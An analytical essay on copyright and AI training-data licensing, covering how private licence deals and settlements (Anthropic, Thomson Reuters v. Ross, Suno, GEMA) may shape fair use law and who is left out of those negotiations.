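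Machine-readable terms are meant to avoid negotiation. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. The file can refuse access but cannot state a price, and developers do not always obey it. Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, lets a publisher attach payment and attribution terms that a crawler can read. It also includes a collective organisation that can negotiate with developers and collect royalties. The publishers Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co. and Vox Media soon joined, but neither Public Knowledge nor the Columbia Journalism Review names a developer that has agreed to pay on these terms.

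Without such agreement, the file is only an offer. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, can give that offer some force by blocking crawlers. It now blocks them by default for its clients unless the crawler has permission or pays, and it has tested a marketplace, Pay Per Crawl, where sites charge for each page. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has signalled that he is open to the idea. The Interactive Advertising Bureau's technical arm would prefer publishers to charge each time their content appears in an answer. Google and Meta attended its workshops, but its protocol is voluntary for AI companies.

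Developers have been more willing to accept general terms that require little of them or that they wrote themselves. Stability AI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, have agreed to honour a registry of works whose owners do not want them used for training. Microsoft has built a Publisher Content Marketplace, which pays publishers by usage. Microsoft was the first buyer, for its Copilot assistant, and hopes to attract others. The marketplace gives publishers something close to a standard contract, but Microsoft is both its operator and its largest customer.

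Rosenblatt thinks that AI companies may take licences that are reasonably priced and easy to administer, but that some would rather carry on without permission than deal with thousands of separate royalty schemes. Collective licensing removes that excuse, but as long as a developer can get the text free and has a plausible fair use defence, it will still compare a convenient licence with paying nothing.

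For much of 2026, British and US publishers tried to make it riskier for AI companies to use their content without paying. Some added "search-only" contracts to their website terms and planned to bill AI companies for other uses, then sue those that did not pay (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*). It is uncertain whether a court would hold a crawler's owner to terms it never expressly accepted. In October, the licensing body NLA Media Access launched a free service that identifies which companies are scraping a publisher's site (Brooker, 2026, *Free AI-scraping detection service to help publishers sign or sue*). The same month, The New York Times joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

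Developers can issue standard terms too, and a large developer may not need publishers or studios to agree to them. In November the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, complained that Meta was "holding publishers over a barrel" with updated terms on AI scraping. It asked the government to publicly back the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK competition regulator, in regulating those terms (Brooker, 2026, *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief*).

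## How private deals feed back into copyright law

One developer's licence can weaken another's fair use defence in four steps:

1. The law is unclear, so a developer cannot tell whether it needs permission to train on a work.
2. A wrong guess could be very expensive, so a cautious developer buys a licence that it may not need.
3. Other copyright owners cite the licence as evidence that a market for such permission exists.
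4. A court that accepts this evidence counts unpaid licence fees as harm under the fourth fair use factor, which gives the next developer a stronger reason to buy.

Suppose a developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning on fair use. Fighting the case would cost $5 million, and losing would cost another $100 million. The expected cost of fighting is $25 million, so a $10 million licence is cheaper, even though the developer is probably within its rights. Fighting would be cheaper only if the developer put its chance of winning above 95%. If the licence then lowers the next developer's chance to 70%, that developer's expected cost of fighting rises to $35 million, and the copyright owner can ask for more.

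The third and fourth steps involve a circular argument that judges have worried about for decades. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee the copier might have paid. If every such fee counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor would favour the owner in every case. Courts therefore have to decide which lost fees count as harm.

### Photocopying at Texaco

The leading case is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientific publishers sued the oil company Texaco because its researchers photocopied journal articles for their files. Texaco had hundreds of researchers, so the two sides agreed to focus on one of them, Donald Chickering, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Texaco subscribed to the journal but had not paid for the extra copies.

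The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled 2–1 for the publishers. The publishers had weak evidence of lost subscriptions, so the fourth factor depended mainly on lost licence fees. To avoid the circular argument, the majority counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. The Copyright Clearance Center's photocopying licence met this test because it gave companies like Texaco a practical way to pay. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the market would not develop unless courts first rejected Texaco's fair use defence.

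Companies had bought the Center's licence as a precaution before any court required it, and their purchases helped to prove that Texaco needed one too. Texaco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but settled in 1995 for a seven-figure sum and agreed to take the Center's licence. The settlement ended any chance that the Supreme Court would reverse the ruling, and the Second Circuit's test still binds federal trial judges in New York.

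### Gibson's account of rights that grow through caution

James Gibson, a law professor at the University of Richmond, described the general pattern in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) and called it "doctrinal feedback". For example, a film producer who shows a copyrighted poster in the background of a scene may have a sound fair use defence. But a lawsuit could delay the film's release, and distributors and insurers want proof of permission, so the producer pays for a licence. After enough producers have paid, a judge may see a functioning market for licensing background posters and treat the next unpaid use as a loss to the owner.

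In this account, owners end up with more control than Congress or any earlier court gave them, even if nobody acts in bad faith or lobbies for a new law. A prudent producer pays for a license, the owner accepts the money, and the judge applies an established test. More uses then become legally doubtful, and cautious users start paying for uses that had once seemed safe.

AI developers have even more reason for caution than film producers, because one training run can involve millions of works, each carrying its own statutory damages. But many developers, unlike Gibson's cautious users, copied first and are now defending dozens of lawsuits. Some of their licences also provide live feeds or archives that they could not easily get elsewhere, so these licences are weak evidence of whether the buyer thought it needed permission under copyright law.

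### The exception for transformative uses

The Second Circuit has limited the circular argument in another way since *Texaco*. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had printed seven small images of concert posters and tickets in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead after it and the owner failed to agree on a license fee. The publisher had paid for other images in the same book. The court still found fair use, because the images served as historical illustrations, a different purpose from the originals. An owner cannot take over the market for a transformative use simply by offering to license it, and a publisher that pays for some images can still rely on fair use for others.

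In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the case that ended the dispute over Google's book scanning, the plaintiffs argued that Google had deprived them of licence fees. As evidence of a market for such licences, they cited the failed class settlement, under which Google would have paid authors. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because the settlement would have given readers far more of each book than Google's search results showed, so it did not prove a market for the more limited use.

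The exception does not protect every transformative use. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its business customers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit found this somewhat transformative, but still counted Fox's lost licence revenue and rejected the fair use defence. The customers' willingness to pay TVEyes was evidence that Fox could have sold something similar. A court is more likely to count a lost fee the more a new service substitutes for what the owner sells.

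### Lou's "procedural market-making"

The hypothesis mentioned earlier from Lou, a legal scholar at the University of Macau, applies the feedback argument to the Anthropic settlement. Lou calls the process "procedural market-making" and expects three effects:

- The payment of about $3,000 a book sets a benchmark, which undermines the argument that no workable market exists.
- The settlement encourages a custom, backed by publishers' associations, that developers pay for training data, much as companies came to pay for photocopying before *Texaco*.
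- Evidence of a functioning market makes it harder for a later developer to argue that its unlicensed training causes no market harm.

The settlement is weak evidence for the first effect, because it probably paid mostly for piracy and granted no training licence. Judge Alsup objected to the pirated library because each pirated copy displaced a sale, so on his reasoning the market Anthropic harmed was the ordinary market for books.

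A court can also learn little from the amount about what training is worth. Every listed title earns the same sum, whether it is a textbook or an old thriller, but buyers in a real market would pay more for some books than others. The lawyers negotiated with the range of statutory damages in mind, and Congress did not design that range to estimate a licence fee.

A later plaintiff might have trouble using the settlement as evidence. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars parties from using a compromise to prove the validity or amount of a disputed claim. A lawyer could argue that the rule allows the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a market exists, but a judge might see little difference between the two purposes. Patent courts are also wary of settlements. In *LaserDynamics v. Quanta* (2012), the federal appeals court for patents held that a licence signed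 on the eve of a trial was not a reliable guide to a reasonable royalty, because the pressure of the lawsuit had influenced the price.

The settlement is better evidence on the narrower question of whether developers could find and pay so many owners, which they often argue would be impossible. The settlement's administrator reached the owners of nearly all the listed works, and owners claimed most of those works. But every listed book had an identification number and a timely registration, so finding and paying the owners was unusually easy. Claiming money for past conduct also differs from agreeing to future training.

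Lou's second effect is more plausible if it works indirectly. The settlement may frighten other developers into buying real training licences, which courts could count as evidence of a market. However, developers began buying such licences well before the settlement. Lou's third effect depends on law as well as fact, because a court can accept that a market exists and still refuse to count the lost fees.

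### Judges disagree about training fees

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025, Judge Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but ruled that copyright law did not entitle the authors to control it. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same conclusion in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He held that lost fees for a transformative use do not count as market harm, because otherwise the fourth fair use factor would always favour the copyright owner.

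Neither judge's reasoning depended on how many licences developers had signed, because both found training highly transformative. But Chhabria thought copyright owners had a much better argument in market dilution, which the record labels are also using against Suno. He also dismissed the fear that paying for training data would stop AI development. If the works were as valuable as developers claimed, he wrote, the developers would find a way to pay for them.

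The US Copyright Office gave licences much more weight in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. The Office thought that training on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative. But it also thought the fourth fair use factor should weigh against unlicensed use wherever licences could meet developers' needs. Where owners and developers could not overcome the barriers to licensing, there would be no functioning market to harm, so the factor might favour fair use.

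The answer could therefore differ between stock photographs, which a few agencies license in bulk, and old forum posts, whose owners are hard to find. The Office surveyed existing licences for its analysis, so private deals had already influenced an official view of the law. Its report doesn't bind courts, but lawyers can cite it and judges can adopt its reasoning.

Under the Copyright Office's approach, developers and copyright owners can change whether training counts as fair use by signing more licensing contracts, but under the approach of Judges Alsup and Chhabria, they can do so only if a higher court first rejects the finding that training is transformative.

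### What *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* decided

The dispute over Ross's search tool produced the clearest trial ruling in favour of counting training fees. The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes a system that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, none of them under copyright. To train it, Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write some 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded by how well they answered it. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and Ross used the memos to teach its system which passages were relevant.

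Thomson Reuters had refused Ross's request for a licence. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the Delaware trial court, rejected Ross's fair use defence. He found market harm both to Westlaw's research business and to a potential market for training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes his statement that the effect on this potential market "is enough".

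Bibas had earlier left market harm to a jury. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he changed his mind because Ross had not shown that the data had no potential licensing market. Placing this burden of proof on the developer strengthens the feedback effect, because a developer will struggle to meet it once anybody has sold a comparable licence, and may struggle even if nobody has.

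Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence argued again on appeal in June 2026 about whether there was a market for headnotes as AI training data. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters cited as evidence of a market that Ross had paid a third party after failing to get a licence. Ross answered that there was no market because nobody else had used headnotes to train AI. The judges questioned whether the analysis should depend on the burden of proof at all.

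The third party was probably LegalEase, and if so, Thomson Reuters' evidence was weak. Ross paid LegalEase to write memos, not for permission to use a copyrighted work. The payment shows that Ross valued training material, but not that owners of legal headnotes sell training licences.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her summary, the reasons for the fair use ruling were that Ross hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The summary does not mention lost training fees. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) likewise explains the fourth-factor ruling by the harm from a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

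Ross advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. That kind of harm would exist even if no owner had ever sold a training licence. An appeals court can also uphold an order without adopting every reason the trial judge gave. The decision therefore gives copyright owners a binding precedent in three states on training a direct competitor, but citing it as a general ruling that developers owe fees for training would overstate it.

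The case may not be over. The court's clerk extended the deadline for seeking a rehearing to November 3, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Ross has said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

### The same argument in the OpenAI litigation

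The suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft could produce the next important ruling on training fees. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing them together in New York, where he must follow *Texaco*, *Bill Graham Archives* and *TVEyes*. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked him to rule for them without a trial. People and groups outside the case have filed dozens of amicus briefs on the question.

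Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in one of these briefs that robust markets for AI training licences already exist and that harm to them counts against fair use. It relies partly on *Texaco*. It also denies that training is transformative, which would take the case outside the exception in *Bill Graham Archives*.

Sag (2026) takes the opposite view on both points in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, although the brief formally supports neither side. Sag argues that training is highly transformative and that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. He also argues that licences bought to gain access or avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible.

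OpenAI's contracts for archives and current articles give Sag's distinction some support. A developer might pay for either even if every judge agreed that training was fair use. But several publishers also sold OpenAI permission to train on their work, and a judge would need to see how the contracts divide the payment before deciding what it was for. The judge may be able to read contracts that the public cannot, because parties to a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from each other.

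Sag's argument about scale is less convincing against the largest plaintiffs. No developer could negotiate with the owner of every web page, but The New York Times has a licensing department and has already sold training rights to Amazon. The Copyright Office's approach would let a judge treat the newspaper's articles differently from posts on an abandoned blog. Developers would then lose cases over the works that are easiest to license and win many of the others. This would reward established rightsholders for building licensing businesses.

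A ruling based on market dilution would make the licences less important, because copyright owners would have to show that AI-generated works compete with theirs and would not need evidence that anyone sells training rights. Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad access to knowledge, opposes the theory. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes its warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". The same concern applies to lost training fees. If a court counted them as market harm in AI cases, owners could more easily demand payment for other new uses.

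### Platform licences that displaced a statute

Private agreements can also make part of a statute irrelevant without any court ruling. *Privatizing Copyright* (Xiyin Tang, 2023) shows how this happened on YouTube and Facebook. Section 512 of the US copyright statute, passed in 1998, protects a platform from liability for its users' uploads if it follows a set procedure. The copyright owner sends a notice, the platform promptly removes the material, and the user can object, for instance by claiming fair use. Courts have held that the owner must consider fair use before sending the notice.

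A user who uploads a film review containing a short clip has a legal procedure for defending the clip under section 512, though a 2016 study cited in *Privatizing Copyright* found that users rarely used it. On the largest platforms, however, whether the clip stays up now depends mainly on confidential licences between the platform and large copyright owners such as Disney or Warner Music. The platform passes the restrictions in these licences on to users through broadly worded terms of service, so a user can break a rule in a contract they are not allowed to read.

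Tang reconstructed these contracts from court filings, news reports, company documents and a leaked agreement between Facebook and copyright holders. The terms left out fair use and gave owners something like moral rights, which let creators object to how others treat their work. US law grants moral rights only for some visual art. The agreements therefore changed the rules themselves as well as how platforms enforced them. Because most of the contracts are secret, Tang's evidence is stronger on whether such terms exist than on how common they are.

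Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms responsible for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to obtain licences and to block works that owners have identified. *Privatizing Copyright* describes the article as requiring private agreements and privately developed filters. YouTube had introduced its automated system, Content ID, more than a decade earlier, so legislators could see that large-scale filtering was feasible.

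The licences came before Article 17 but did not necessarily cause it. Record companies and other copyright owners had campaigned for the law because they thought YouTube paid them too little. Legislators borrowed the licences and filters, but they also protected quotation, criticism and parody and required platforms to give users a way to complain. This restored some of the protection for users that the US contracts had removed.

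US music law is a more direct example of deals shaping official rules. *Privatizing Copyright* notes that a change in the law removed public policy as a consideration in setting streaming companies' compulsory licence rates. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 requires the judges who set songwriters' streaming royalties to estimate what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed to, and lets them consider voluntary licences as evidence.

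The loss of a licence can suddenly affect a platform's users, as happened on TikTok. Its licence with Universal expired on January 31, 2024, after the companies failed to agree on new terms. TikTok removed Universal's recordings and muted existing videos that used them. Copyright law had not changed, and users had no part in the negotiations. The companies signed a new agreement in May that brought the music back and included payment terms and commitments on unauthorised AI-generated music.

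### Have deals replaced the law?

Platform licences are the best evidence that deals can replace law, because they govern everyday conduct that a statute was supposed to govern. AI training looks different because courts have decided several important disputes over it, and legislators have imposed duties that no contract can remove.

| Dispute or duty | What private deals provide | What courts or legislators have done |
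|---|---|---|
| Pirated books in the United States | A price of about $3,000 for each listed book | A trial judge ruled against Anthropic's library, but no appeals court has reviewed the ruling |
| Training chatbots on lawfully obtained text in the United States | Licences with dozens of publishers | Trial rulings favour developers; the OpenAI cases are pending |
| Training a direct rival to Westlaw | Nothing, because Thomson Reuters refused a licence | The Third Circuit rejected fair use |
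| Song lyrics in Germany | A standard licence offered by GEMA | A Munich court ruled against OpenAI |
| Getty's photographs in the United Kingdom | Licences from Getty and other agencies | The High Court rejected most of Getty's case against Stability AI |
| Disclosure of training data in the EU | Whatever the parties choose to announce | Developers must publish a summary |

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a court ruled before the two sides had agreed on a licence. In September 2024 GEMA, the German royalty society, offered AI developers a standard licence for 30% of their net income from generative AI. Two months later it sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The court held that the EU exception for text and data mining,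 which permits some automated copying for analysis, did not cover the memorised lyrics.

The ruling gave developers a reason to take GEMA's existing offer seriously. The court did not have to find a functioning market for training licences, because German law has no equivalent of the open-ended US fair use test. The influence of private deals on copyright law is therefore mainly a US problem, although a German court may consider customary licence fees when it calculates damages.

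A week earlier, the High Court in London had given developers a better result. Getty Images had accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty photographs. Getty dropped its main training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The judge ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model did not store the photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over generated images that contained its watermark.

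The London and Munich rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the judges were considering different models, works and evidence. But they changed the bargaining position of copyright owners in opposite ways. A photo agency that wants a British licence fee for training done abroad now has a weak legal threat, while a German songwriter whose lyrics appear in a chatbot's answers has a strong one. The price each side considers good depends partly on what a court would do. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser (1979) called this "bargaining in the shadow of the law" in an article about divorce settlements.

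Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and a private deal can't exempt them. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name their main public datasets and list the top 10% of web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The template also asks whether a developer has taken commercial licences, but not what it paid, so the parties can keep the price secret.

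EU law also affects whether the parties need a deal. The 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the right. An owner who makes a valid reservation can sell permission. The statute therefore gives the owner a bargaining position before any deal is signed, whereas in the United States a developer that buys a licence may help to create evidence of the owner's right.

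Private deals can settle matters that the law doesn't address or would remedy poorly. A court could not easily order a newspaper to supply OpenAI with a live feed, or decide how many songs a Suno subscriber may download. Deals also give developers some certainty while they wait for an appellate ruling on chatbot training. If the Supreme Court eventually decides that such training is fair use, the part of a licence that buys permission to train will lose most of its value in the United States, though publishers could still sell access. If it decides that such training is not fair use, courts and negotiators will be able to use the prices in existing contracts as a starting point.

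## Who negotiates and who is left out

If courts and negotiators start from the prices in existing contracts, the parties that agreed to those prices will influence what everyone else pays or receives. Few people have had a say in those prices. A party usually gets into a copyright negotiation with an AI developer because it has some combination of registered rights, a large catalogue, money for a lawsuit and the power to withhold something the developer needs.

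The music company BMG never sued Suno, but in August 2026 it signed a licence that also settled Suno's past use of its catalogue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*. Mumsnet had a large archive and was willing to threaten a lawsuit, but it had little to withhold from OpenAI because its posts were already online.

| Party | What it brings | What it lacks |
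|---|---|---|
| Major record labels | Millions of recordings, money to sue, new releases to withhold | Full control of artists' names and voices |
| Large publishers | Archives, fresh articles or books, legal departments | A hold over text that developers have already used |
| Film studios | Famous characters that a developer cannot safely generate without permission | Control of performers' likenesses |
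| Author groups | Members, contact lists, publicity | Copyrights of their own |
| Lawyers for a class | Money to sue, and a release covering every class member | The power to license future uses for people who never agreed |

Author groups had some influence on the Anthropic settlement, although they look weak in this table. Saunders reports that Judge Alsup was concerned about undue influence by the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers. The Guild also gave the settlement's administrator contact details for authors. But the class's lawyers could offer to end claims against Anthropic over 482,460 works, which no author or association could have done.

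### Books that did not qualify

Some authors were left out of the Anthropic settlement because their publishers had not registered the copyrights, although their contracts required it. These authors learned of the omission only from the settlement. Registering a book cost $45 to $65 in 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic downloaded the books, and each missing registration cost the book's owners about $3,000.

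Macmillan acknowledged that the omissions were largely its fault and promised to pay its authors what they would have received. Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done so (*Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). Macmillan may struggle to work out which authors it owes, because apparently only one of the two pirate datasets is publicly available.

Registration did not help everyone whose writing was in a listed book. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that publishers usually register an anthology as a collective work, and that this registration covers the selection and arrangement but not stories whose authors kept their copyrights. Those authors probably get nothing. Translators who worked for a flat fee probably get nothing either, because only someone entitled to royalties counts as a "beneficial owner".

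A proposed class action against Meta may have a narrower class than the Anthropic settlement, because a book would need an ISBN and Amazon's own identifier would not be enough. According to Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?*, this would probably exclude most self-published and independently published books, even those with registered copyrights. Authors outside a class keep their right to sue, but they cannot opt into or out of any settlement it reaches.

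Small publishers do better in a class settlement than in the licensing market if their books qualify. A listed title from a three-person press earns the same as one from Macmillan. In a licensing negotiation, the same press may have too few titles to justify the developer's legal costs. But a small press has no more say over a settlement's terms than an author does. Dames of Detection, the company behind the mystery publisher Level Best Books, asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for a higher payment and a longer list of eligible books, and the court refused both.

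The class was open to foreign owners, but Wolters Kluwer notes that they are less likely to have registered their works in the United States. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked unsuccessfully for wider coverage. The owner of an unregistered foreign work can sue under US law but cannot get statutory damages, so the case may not be worth bringing.

Some foreign creators are better represented in their home countries, because a royalty society bargains and sues for them. In July 2026, GEMA, the German society, won its case against Suno in Germany. The court ordered the company to disclose its revenue and pay damages in an amount still to be set. The ruling is not final. Koda, the Danish society, is suing Suno in Copenhagen.

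### Independent musicians' own suits

Tony Justice, a country singer and full-time truck driver, sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York in June 2025, a year after the major labels did. The complaints argued that the labels' litigation had shut independent artists out. Justice and the other plaintiffs want to represent independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has appeared on streaming services since January 2021. One of Justice's songs has more than 8 million streams, but a single artist's catalogue is too small to interest a developer that needs millions of recordings.

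Both suits have survived attempts to dismiss them, though with different claims. In May 2026 the New York court let the musicians pursue a claim that Udio had bypassed technical controls on access to recordings, but dismissed their claim that Udio's songs were unauthorised adaptations of theirs, according to a Bloomberg Law case summary (2026). In August Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed both kinds of claim against Suno, Music Business Worldwide reported. The musicians had not identified any Suno song that resembled one of their own, but they supplied about 100 that resembled other people's songs. Saylor thought it plausible that Suno had imitated theirs too, though they will need better evidence to win.

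In June 2026 Hagens Berman, a large plaintiffs' law firm, joined both cases. A class action gives musicians access to a law firm's money and expertise, though they still lack a large catalogue to bargain with.

Another group, led by David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, sued Suno and Udio in October 2025. It added claims under Illinois laws on biometric privacy and the commercial use of a person's identity. In March 2026 it sued Google, alleging that the company had used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music to build its Lyria 3 generator. Google was the group's fourth target, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026).

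Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels and distributors, signed an agreement with Udio in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. A musician whose label or distributor is not a Merlin member gets no benefit from that agreement. If a judge certifies one of the proposed classes, class members will be able to opt out, but nobody has offered them a choice yet.

Independents bear much of the harm that the labels complained about, because streaming services pay them from the same royalty pools that AI-generated songs dilute. By April 2026, Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, 44% of its uploads.

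### Performers whose label decides

A session guitarist usually owns no copyright in the recording and so has even less to bargain with than Justice. Universal and Warner said their artists could choose whether to take part in the new AI services, but neither company announced the same choice for session players.

Such players do have a union contract. The American Federation of Musicians has had "new use" clauses in its agreements with record companies since at least the 1940s. Under the current clause, a label that uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement" must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union contract for that purpose. It must also tell the union which recordings are involved, who the artists were and who received the licence.

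In its June 2026 suit over the Suno and Udio deals, the American Federation of Musicians alleges that Universal and Warner have not identified the recordings they licensed (*Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*). If that is true, a musician who played on the labels' recordings can't tell whether they have a claim.

Universal reads the clause more narrowly, saying it applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. On that reading, musicians would get nothing under the clause for AI training until the union had negotiated a rate for it. Warner accuses the union of suing to gain an advantage in talks over the next contract, in which AI is the main issue. Both labels have asked the judge to dismiss the case.

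Featured artists have a further argument, because a label may own a recording without owning the singer's identity. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), a law firm article, distinguishes between permission to train a model, permission to use its output, and permission to ask for a living artist by name. A label that can license a recording for training may have no right to let users ask for the singer by name.

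Jason Isbell's suit against Suno depends on this distinction. On November 24, 2026, it grew from four named plaintiffs to 20, including The Chicks and the estate of the soul singer Sam Moore. They allege that Suno's licensed v6 model still accepts artists' names, and that asking for the musician Franz Nicolay produced accordion-led folk-punk. Suno says its models convert a name into a general description of the music. On November 25, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new complaint, which does not settle whether the plaintiffs' argument is right. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) nevertheless treats the order as a sign of the suit's strength.

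### Users, libraries and researchers

The people who use a licensed service have no rights to trade, so Suno's subscribers could only accept the new download limits or leave.

Users of older platforms face similar limits. *The Emperor's New Copyright*, by law professor Kristelia García (2023), describes a major label that took the advertising revenue from someone else's parody video on YouTube. A parody may be fair use, but YouTube's system lets the label claim the money first. García reports that YouTube was handling more than four million such claims a day.

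University libraries negotiate licences with publishers, but the researchers bound by the terms are rarely present. A historian may have a good fair use argument for running software over thousands of articles and still be unable to do it because the library's licence forbids it. *Contractual Override*, by Hansen, Xu and Samberg, describes publishers threatening to claim damages from libraries and cutting off an entire campus over one person's alleged misuse. Two of the three work for Authors Alliance and the third for a university library, so they write as advocates for these users.

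Some libraries can push back on contract terms. Planet Labs, a satellite imagery company, proposed a contract that would have made the University of California, Berkeley liable for everything its users did with the images, but Berkeley got the clause removed. FinELib, which buys for Finnish universities and public libraries, failed to reach a deal with the American Chemical Society in 2024 because they could not agree on liability. A small college without licensing specialists is less likely to win such an argument, and if it rejects the contract, its researchers lose access.

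AI licensing may make it harder for libraries to negotiate research rights with publishers. A publisher that can license its archive to Microsoft for training has a new reason to forbid computational research under a library subscription. US law has no clear rule against contracts that remove fair use rights. EU law overrides some of these terms, including those that stop research organisations from mining text they can lawfully access.

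### How the money reaches an author

Being represented in a deal does not guarantee a large share of the money. Under the Anthropic settlement's default split, the author and publisher of a trade book each get about $1,550. An author who owes an agent the usual 15% keeps about $1,320 before tax. The author's contract can set a different split.

In 2024 HarperCollins used the same split for a training licence, offering some authors half of a $5,000 fee for letting an AI company train on one book for three years. Authors could refuse, but they had no control over the price.

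Lea Bishop, a law professor, objected to publishers getting any money from the Anthropic settlement. She argued that the damages belonged to authors and that publishers had gained influence over the distribution plan through an undisclosed agreement to share fees with the class's lawyers. The Authors Guild disputes her account. Judge Martínez-Olguín would not let Bishop speak at the hearing because she was not a class member. The judge later overruled her objection and found that the lawyers had represented the class adequately.

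The developer pays the record label, which credits featured artists under contracts that are mostly secret. The label may first deduct advances it has already paid them. Session players depend on the disputed union clause for payment.

### Do licence fees protect large developers?

Small developers are also missing from most negotiations, and both Afiesh and Saunders fear that settlements will shut them out. But Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is a poor measure of the cost of entering the market, because a newcomer can avoid such a payment by not downloading pirated books. Alsup's ruling would let it buy and scan print copies instead. At an assumed $20 each, copies of all 482,460 listed titles would cost less than $10 million, plus scanning.

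Licence fees are a better test. The table compares budgets of different sizes with $50 million, the most that Meta has agreed to pay News Corp in a year.

| Budget | Amount | $50 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's capital spending in 2025 | About $72 billion | 0.07% |
| Suno's funding round of June 2026 | Just over $400 million | About 12% |
| Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, as estimated by Stanford's AI Index | $170 million | 29% |
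| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, by the company's own figure | $5.6 million | About 900% |

The budgets don't all cover the same costs. DeepSeek's figure, for instance, leaves out staff, earlier experiments and hardware purchases. But the comparison supports the usual reply to Afiesh, that licences are a minor expense for a well-funded company. Meta's News Corp contract is very small relative to its resources.

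The same licence fee is harder on a start-up, which has to pay before it has any users, than on Meta, which can spread the cost over billions of them. A developer also needs more than one licence. Fifteen licences at $20 million each, the low end of what Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times, would cost $300 million a year. That is 0.4% of Meta's capital spending but three-quarters of what Suno raised in June. Most publishers would accept much less than the Times. At $5 million each, the top of the range that OpenAI was reportedly offering in 2024, the total falls to $75 million.

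Large developers can also pay with things other than cash, as OpenAI reportedly did when it gave News Corp credits for OpenAI's services. A start-up can offer shares, but a publisher may not want shares in a company that could soon fail.

Suno shows that a start-up can grow large enough to buy licences, but it built its business on models trained without the labels' permission. By February 2026 it had more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, told Rolling Stone in 2024 that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started out with label deals. A start-up that seeks permission first will have to raise money from investors who may think the same way, and then compete with Suno for customers.

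Fees based on revenue would reduce this disadvantage. Under GEMA's standard licence, for example, a company with no income would owe little or nothing. The arrangement works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't count how often a model draws on a newspaper, stop users from saving songs, or withdraw an old version that people have already downloaded. They would struggle to honour the terms that Udio and Suno accepted, whatever the fee.

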